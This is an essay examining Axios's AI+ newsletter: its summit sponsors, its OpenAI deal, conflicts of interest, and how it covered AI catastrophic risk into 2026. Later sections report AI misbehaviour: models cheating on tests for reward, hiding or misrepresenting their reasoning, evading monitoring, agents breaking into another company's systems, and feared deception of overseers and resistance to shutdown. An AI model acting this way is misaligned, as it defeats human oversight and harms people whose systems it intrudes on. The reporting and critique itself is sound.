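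Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, thought AI companies could do good but said that "empathetic" was not the first word that came to mind for their leaders. He warned that both left and right would come after them with "pitchforks". Warner put unemployment among recent graduates at 9% and offered to bet that it would reach 30% or 35% before 2028. But he dismissed a proposed moratorium on new data centres as "idiocy". Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, talked about harm to children. He hoped that two recent jury verdicts against Meta, in cases about teenagers' mental health, would be a "wake-up call to Congress".

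Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said the administration could support AI and still respond to public fears. According to Axios, when interviewers pressed him on jobs, child safety and prices, he kept returning to President Trump's promise on energy costs and gave no new details about safeguards. This is one of the better moments in the coverage because readers also learn what he avoided.

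The speakers included politicians from both parties but were less varied in other ways. Apart from the politicians and Kratsios, the main interviewees were executives from Meta, Lockheed Martin, the coding company Replit and the power company Constellation. The programme had no trade unionist, parent or independent AI researcher, which left politicians to represent the public's fears about AI. The first summit had a broader mix of speakers, including Bateman and a representative of news publishers.

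### Who pays for the summits

The September 2025 summit's three sponsors were the Center for Audit Quality, Hewlett Packard Enterprise and Intuit, none of which is a frontier AI lab. Anthropic's founders appeared in the opening interview, but the company did not sponsor the event.

Six months later, Anthropic was among the seven sponsors that Axios (2026) named for the March summit. The others were Accenture Federal Services, Adobe, Allison, Build American AI, Skydio and UnitedHealth Group. Anthropic had good reasons to want an audience of officials that week, as it was in a dispute with the Pentagon. The AI+ issue of 26 March linked to an Axios report that the two sides' deal might be revived.

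Build American AI is an advocacy group that campaigns for a single national AI policy in place of state laws. It is the nonprofit arm of Leading the Future, a political fund whose early donors included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Curi reported Brockman's later retreat. Nonprofits of this type do not have to name their donors. Anthropic had given $20 million that February to a rival group that favours regulation, so Axios was taking money from both sides of this political fight. Kratsios used one of the main interviews to promote the White House's new legislative framework, a subject close to one of Build American AI's main aims, a federal law to override state laws.

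Sponsors speak in a segment called View from the Top, which Axios labels as sponsored. The four speakers in March came from Accenture Federal Services, Adobe, Anthropic and UnitedHealth, all sponsors of the summit. Axios put their remarks at the end of its article about the summit, under "Content from the sponsors' segments". For September 2025, Axios (2025) called them "the sponsored View From the Top conversations", and all three of that summit's sponsors took part. Not every sponsor speaks in the segment. Allison, Build American AI and Skydio also sponsored the March summit but did not take part. Whether a sponsor speaks may depend on how much it spends.

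As one would expect from paid appearances, the speakers promoted their companies' interests, and Axios printed their statistics without checking them. Sandeep Dadlani of UnitedHealth said that a programme for predicting patients' costs was 95.6% accurate and could, at scale, remove $500 billion or $600 billion of administrative waste. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of public policy, said that more than 70% of Americans wanted the government to play a role in the future of AI, a position Anthropic shares.

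At other Axios events, the publisher, Nicholas Johnston, conducts these conversations and reporters conduct the rest. Axios' 2026 programme for the Cannes advertising festival listed him as moderator for guests from Amazon Web Services, iHeartMedia and the Associated Press. At Axios' *Winning Influence & Information in the AI Era*, he was to interview a co-founder of Rokk Solutions, the firm presenting the event. Johnston was also on the staff list for all three AI+ Summits of 2026, so he probably does the same job there. This arrangement means Fried and Curi don't have to flatter sponsors they may soon need to investigate.

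A guest in the room may not understand the distinction. The online programmes for 2026 listed the View from the Top speakers under their own heading but did not identify the segment as sponsored, so someone who read only the programme could take "View from the Top" for an honour.

### The agreement with OpenAI

Axios's other link to a frontier lab is a contract with OpenAI. Under the agreement, which the two companies announced in January 2025, OpenAI would help pay for Axios to open local newsrooms in Pittsburgh, Kansas City, Boulder and Huntsville. In return, ChatGPT could draw on Axios's journalism in its answers, with credit and links. Axios also received access to OpenAI's technology.

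Axios discloses the agreement in some, but not all, of its stories about OpenAI. In the standard wording, it tells readers that OpenAI has access to part of its archive, helps fund the four local newsrooms and provides some AI tools, and that Axios keeps its editorial independence. The third item in AI+ on 26 March 2026 was about OpenAI's decision to close its video app, Sora, but the online text of that issue has no disclosure. Axios also did not mention there that Anthropic, which appeared in the "Training data" links, had sponsored the summit described in the lead story.

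Axios both covers AI and buys it for use on its business side. In *Episode 190* of The Rebooting Show, a podcast about the media business, the host introduced an interview with an Axios executive by saying that AI was eliminating "a lot of rote work" at the company, particularly in the work that brings in revenue. OpenAI has also advertised VandeHei as a speaker at its event *AI in News Organizations*, on how newsrooms can use AI responsibly.

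### The conflict of interest and the claim of independence

The objection to these ties is that Axios depends on companies it is supposed to scrutinize. OpenAI helps pay for some of Axios's local journalism, and Anthropic has bought time at its flagship AI event. Even without orders from above, a reporter's awareness of these ties could influence small decisions, such as which executive gets the opening interview or whether to ask an awkward follow-up question.

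The objection is stronger because VandeHei both runs the company that sells the sponsorships and conducted the Amodei interview, even if Johnston keeps the sponsors' conversations away from reporters. On the Rebooting podcast, the Axios executive openly described the company as an "influence business" that reaches people with power. She and the host also discussed how live events work when they are meant to inform "the right people" and are not merely "sponsor driven".

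Axios says its journalism is independent, and the way it staffs its events gives the claim some support. It advertised for an events editor who would plan the programme, edit the coverage and ensure that events "reflect our editorial standards". The choice of guests is some evidence that this works. Axios' June 2026 programme in New York included Alex Bores, a state legislator who had sponsored an AI safety law. The fund Leading the Future was trying to defeat his campaign for Congress, and Axios had accepted sponsorship from the fund's nonprofit arm less than three months before the event.

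The newsletter's treatment of OpenAI also counts against the crudest version of the objection, that Axios sells favourable coverage. On 26 March it described the company's consumer products as unprofitable and a source of "legal and reputational risk". In October Fried and Mills led with Curi's report on the researchers' revolt, which was unflattering to both OpenAI and Anthropic.

Critical stories cannot rule out a milder bias, because nobody outside Axios can see which interviews it did not request or which articles it dropped. A fair test would compare AI+'s coverage of Anthropic before and after Anthropic became a sponsor, using a similar company that was never a sponsor as a control, but one summit provides too little evidence for this.

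Readers can reasonably ask to know who sponsors the summits. Axios listed the sponsors on its website after both Washington summits, but not in the AI+ issues sent to subscribers the next morning. Naming all seven sponsors in March would have added about 20 words to a 1,012-word issue.

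## How the newsletter has covered AI risk

In its second week, AI+ led the issue of 25 July 2023 with Scott Rosenberg's story "Follow the AI money". Rosenberg raised the possibility that AI could destroy humanity but treated it as less urgent than money. He argued that the most important question about AI was how its creators "intend to profit from it".

Rosenberg's reason was that the source of the profits would decide whom the technology served, and whether it empowered people or exploited them. An AI company could sell subscriptions, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT at $20 a month. It could also sell services to other businesses, as Microsoft planned to do at $30 per user, or advertising, which depends on collecting personal data. Because running the models was expensive, Rosenberg expected the free versions to get worse. He also expected companies' pledges of responsibility to last "only as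 long as investors' cash". OpenAI had capped its investors' returns, and Anthropic was a public benefit corporation, a legal form that lets a company weigh other goals against profit. He thought determined leaders with good lawyers could undo either arrangement.

Much of this has held up. OpenAI dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025, and by February 2026 AI+ was reporting on advertising in ChatGPT. Rosenberg's ranking of the two questions is harder to defend. A company that needs revenue may release a model before anyone has made it safe, so pursuing profit is one way AI could become dangerous. Researchers who spoke to Axios in 2026 feared this. Rosenberg's argument helps explain their fear, but it gives no reason to think a catastrophe is unlikely.

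The rest of that issue also focused on present harms. The second item covered a lawsuit accusing the insurer Cigna of using an algorithm to deny about 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna replied that the press had "grossly mischaracterized" a simple tool. The issue included one line, under "Training data", about a Senate hearing that afternoon with Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio as witnesses.

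Five days later, Rosenberg sounded more worried. Axios AM led with his article about developers who cannot explain their own systems, under the headline "AI's scariest secret". He wrote that AI developers all knew about the problem but few other people understood it, and he quoted Alex Karp, the head of the software company Palantir, saying much the same. He also noted that a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time, while older software gives the same output for the same input. That is weak evidence, since developers add randomness to the answers on purpose, and randomness doesn't show that a system is poorly understood. His better evidence was a new paper in which four researchers got the major chatbots to ignore their safeguards. A reader of both articles might have wondered how Rosenberg could rank the danger below the business model if nobody could predict what the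 systems would do.

### Twenty lead stories from 2024 and 2025

A sample of 20 issues partly covers the next two years. Eighteen are from 2024, none of them from July to November, and two are from 2025. The table sorts the issues by the headline and opening lines of the lead story.

| Subject of the lead story | Issues | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Products, business and infrastructure | 9 | Apple's AI plans, AI on corporate boards, spending on data centres |
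| The industry's technical direction | 2 | Large models against small ones, the meaning of "open" AI |
| Copyright and publishers' work | 2 | The New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft |
| Spam, misinformation and fake video | 2 | Meta's AI features, OpenAI's Sora |
| Unreliable AI | 2 | Chatbots that invent facts |
| Regulation and enforcement | 2 | False advertising about AI |
| Long-term danger | 1 | An open letter |
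| Jobs | 0 | |
| Privacy | 0 | |

Axios covered jobs and privacy outside the sample, which has zeros for both. It led with jobs on 18 September 2025, and Fried's series on personal data ran separately. Within the sample, Axios mentioned workers' fear of losing their jobs at the start of the 12 June 2025 lead, before turning to executives who make digital copies of themselves.

Copyright was more prominent in the newsletter's lead stories. Axios began 2024 with Megan Morrone's forecast that legal fights over copyright would shape AI that year faster than legislation would. In June, it led with publishers' complaints about the search startup Perplexity, which Forbes had threatened with legal action. The lead stories on misuse were about deception. In April, Axios warned that Meta's new AI features could worsen spam and misinformation on Facebook and Instagram. In December, it described the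 wide release of Sora as a large experiment with video that is "photorealistic but fake".

Loss of control mostly came up in passing. When Amazon removed automatic checkout from its grocery stores in April 2024, Rosenberg called the decision a slap in the face to AI's "direst doomsayers" as well as its cheerleaders. On 7 May, Axios covered an interview in which Elon Musk predicted that more than 99% of intelligence would eventually be digital and said he did not know what role humans would then have. The headline was that his company SpaceX used almost no AI. In January 2025, Axios wrote in a story about video generators that fiercer competition makes companies more likely to put release dates ahead of safety, and researchers made much the same complaint 20 months later.

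The only lead about long-term danger was dismissive. On 5 June 2024, Axios predicted that the "latest open letter" seeking to slow AI would be as ineffectual as the last, and said the argument over long-term dangers had "largely lost the interest of tech companies" intent on dominating the next big platform. The letter was probably *A Right to Warn about Advanced AI*, which current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published the day before. If so, it was unfair to describe it as an attempt to slow AI, because the signatories mainly wanted protection for employees who raise concerns. Axios was right about the companies, which went on to build faster. But that same afternoon, at the AI+ Summit in New York, Fried interviewed Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, who said people needed to think more "holistically" about possible "civilization-scale bad outcomes"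 in the coming decades, according to Axios (2024).

### The extinction debate of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic and accused the frontier labs of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend), publicly backed him. Hubinger put the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10%.

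Axios published at least four articles about this the next day. The first, VandeHei and Allen's *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), appeared just after 6am in Washington. Herb Scribner's explainer, *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), was out by early afternoon. *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* is the most useful of the four for a newcomer, because it explains why researchers give such estimates and how the public hears them. Inside a lab, a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand for great uncertainty about something new, but to other people it sounds like Boeing's head of safety announcing before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe.

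The article sorted the fears into a few broad groups. People might use powerful AI to make biological weapons or attack infrastructure. A system might deceive its overseers and resist being shut down. AI might improve itself faster than humans could follow. Axios quoted Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who had joined the company's board that Wednesday. He expected humans to lose control permanently if anyone built superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) without more robust alignment.

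Axios also addressed the suspicion that Hubinger's post was "fear marketing" ahead of a stock market listing that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. It answered that prominent people had given similar figures for years. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate, had put the chance of extinction at 10% to 20%, Musk had gone as high as 20%, and Amodei had given his 25% at the AI+ Summit. This is a fair answer to the idea that Anthropic invented the number for the listing, but a weaker one to the idea that such warnings help sell AI, since Musk and Amodei both sell it. The estimates also measure different things, because Hubinger was talking about extinction within ten years and Amodei's wording was broader. Axios quoted nobody who considers the risk negligible, so readers could not learn why some experts reject these numbers.

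Madison Mills (2026) published an interview with Coxon that evening, *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*. She tested the marketing theory by asking what he stood to gain. Coxon had left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told her. Mills added that he still owned equity in OpenAI, his previous employer.

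The forfeited shares are good evidence that Coxon is sincere, but they have no bearing on whether he is right. The word "whistleblower" in the headline is stronger than the interview supports. Coxon told Mills he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its competitors, but he was worried about what would come next: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." He added that models' awareness that researchers are testing them had become a daily part of the work. Mills did not include a reply from Anthropic.

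### Mills's scoop of 24 November

Eleven weeks later, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be released safely. She cited more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, many more sources than she had before. Some of these people thought the problem fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. People at both companies were also discussing whether to keep future frontier models for internal use.

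Mills described two general worries. Developers train models by rewarding them for passing tests, and more capable models become better at earning the reward by cheating. Developers have also relied on reading the reasoning that models write before they act, but her sources said the most advanced models now show less of it and sometimes produce a misleading version.

The public evidence in the story supports part of this. As evidence of how strong the internal models were, Mills cited the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that an Anthropic mathematician produced with an unreleased version of Claude. Her example of the danger was an attack that July in which OpenAI's agents, working on a coding test, broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. She also quoted a public post from September in which Hubinger wrote that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe".

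How widely employees share the fear is less certain. Mills did not say how many of her sources worked at each company, how many worked at neither, or what fraction of the staff "many" represents. Alarmed people are more likely than others to talk to a reporter about it. She quoted only one researcher, unnamed, whose remark was a prediction about models smarter than humans, which by her own account do not yet exist. She provided no test results or documents for her strongest claim, that the models had proved "difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests". The website's headline, "models too powerful to ever release", also went further than some of her sources, who expected a solution.

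Neither company denied the report in the replies that Mills printed. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company might slow down or hold back even at a cost, and had already delayed training a model so that it could improve security first. The spokesperson also said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". That is also an objection to the remedy at the end of Mills's story, in which the companies would keep their best models to themselves and offer outsiders only limited products based on them. A model that can cheat or deceive its monitors can do so while working for its makers.

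The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of the technology behind chatbots, responded within hours. "As ever some of this may be PR," Marcus (2026) wrote in *Employees at OpenAI and Anthropic are panicking*, "but some of it seems to reflect genuine fear." He thought "powerful" was a vague word and that the real problem was giving internet access to agents nobody could control. He wanted the companies to withdraw such agents until they had adequate safeguards. Marcus is skeptical of AI hype, so his taking the story seriously carries some weight. But his post does little to confirm what Mills found, because he was mostly reacting to her reporting and it suited a view he had held since 2022.

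### The reporters, Fried and the founders

Axios AM twice ran Mills's reporting beside the founders' opinions that autumn. *AI's black box* (Allen, 2026), the issue of 4 September, opened with a Behind the Curtain column in which Allen and VandeHei complained that the labs were racing ahead without any required oversight. Directly below it, a short news item by Mills reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, was better than earlier models at avoiding monitoring. She attributed the larger worry, that monitoring would keep getting harder, to OpenAI's chief scientist.

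The column grew more insistent over the autumn. On 10 September, VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *We're living in an AI twilight zone*, were still explaining why most people found AI only modestly useful while many of those building it feared it could destroy humanity. They acknowledged that critics heard "either hypocrisy or fear-based marketing" in the warnings, but replied that the labs see new models weeks before the public does, and so may be warning about progress that outsiders cannot see. This is a reason to listen to the labs, but it also means that outsiders cannot check their warnings.

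By 24 November the two founders had made up their minds. In a piece Allen published in that day's Axios AM, they told the media, the White House and Congress to "believe" the AI companies. They wanted Congress to make AI its only short-term priority and the government to force companies to put safety and cyber defence first. They also asked leaders to speak honestly to the public about AI nearly every day.

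Their evidence was too weak for their conclusion. They first conceded that powerful people exaggerate what they have built, then asked readers to make an exception for AI. They cited "near-daily glitches at airports or banks" as evidence without connecting them to AI. They also cited Axios's reporting on "two dozen researchers inside these companies". This appears to refer to Mills's scoop, and if so, it overstates her sourcing, because she described sources familiar with the debates and said that some of the people she spoke to were outside the companies. AM ran a shortened version of her report directly above the column. That version left out the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic, so readers were told to believe an allegation without seeing how the companies had responded.

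In Axios's last issue of Login, Fried stated her own, much milder view that enthusiasm for technology needs to come with an awareness of its pitfalls. This is a principle for a reporter, and it includes no estimate of the chance of catastrophe or request to Congress.

AI+ does not appear to have taken an editorial position on AI risk. None of the 20 sampled issues opens with a call for a law or a pause, and Mills attributed the remedies in her November scoop to other people. Its writers do give their own opinions about what matters, as Rosenberg did about profit and Curi did about the influence of researchers, but in those cases they did not say what governments should do.

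### Too much fear, or too little too late

After Coxon's resignation, several writers argued that talk of extinction serves the AI industry. Richard Seymour argued in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that insiders who call their work dangerous are also calling it supremely important and worthy of enormous investment. In *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball wrote that the industry itself had imposed the story of AI destroying humanity. Natasha Lennard argued in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (2026) that presenting a choice between apocalypse and redemption draws attention away from data centres and military AI. Semafor's technology editor, Reed Albergotti, warned in *We have nothing to fear but AI fear itself* (2026) that people who blindly believe the advocates will miss risks such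 as economic upheaval.

In Fox News' *AI extinction warnings dominate headlines after ex-Anthropic employee’s viral post* (2026), a columnist came closer to blaming journalists. He wrote that reporters had little idea how serious the threat was, and that the "sheer volume of coverage" had fed a sense of crisis. These critics were writing about AI executives or the news media in general, and no named critic seems to have made the charge against AI+.

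The criticism fits Axios as a company better than it fits the newsletter's reporters. Axios ran two headlines about AI killing everyone on the same day, neither on a story by Fried's team, and "believe them" is close to the attitude Albergotti had warned against. Mills's sources, by contrast, were largely complaining about executives. Several told her their bosses had lost touch with the severity of the risks, and others feared those bosses would choose profits over safety. A report that a company's best models may be unfit to sell is also poor advertising for the company.

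Seymour's argument still counts somewhat against the November scoop, because the story's description of the danger also makes the models sound impressive. Some of the sources for that description may own shares in the companies. Mills had told readers what Coxon owned, but she did not say whether her later sources held equity.

No prominent critic appears to have made the opposite complaint, that AI+ played down catastrophic risk until late, but the newsletter's own issues lend it some support. Rosenberg ranked extinction below business models in 2023, and the only lead story on long-term danger in the issues sampled treated a warning as futile. In September 2025, the newsletter left out Amodei's 25% figure. On 5 January 2026, Axios was still returning to Rosenberg's question about business models, calling 2026 AI's "show me the money" year.

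There are reasons to judge AI+ leniently. In 2024 chatbots were still inventing facts and copyright lawsuits were under way, so an editor could sensibly lead with those. Fried interviewed Toner about catastrophe that June, and Rosenberg's article on unexplained systems had appeared a year earlier. The sample is also missing the months of 2024 in which AI+ had the most reason to lead with catastrophic risk, when California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic harm from AI that the governor then vetoed.
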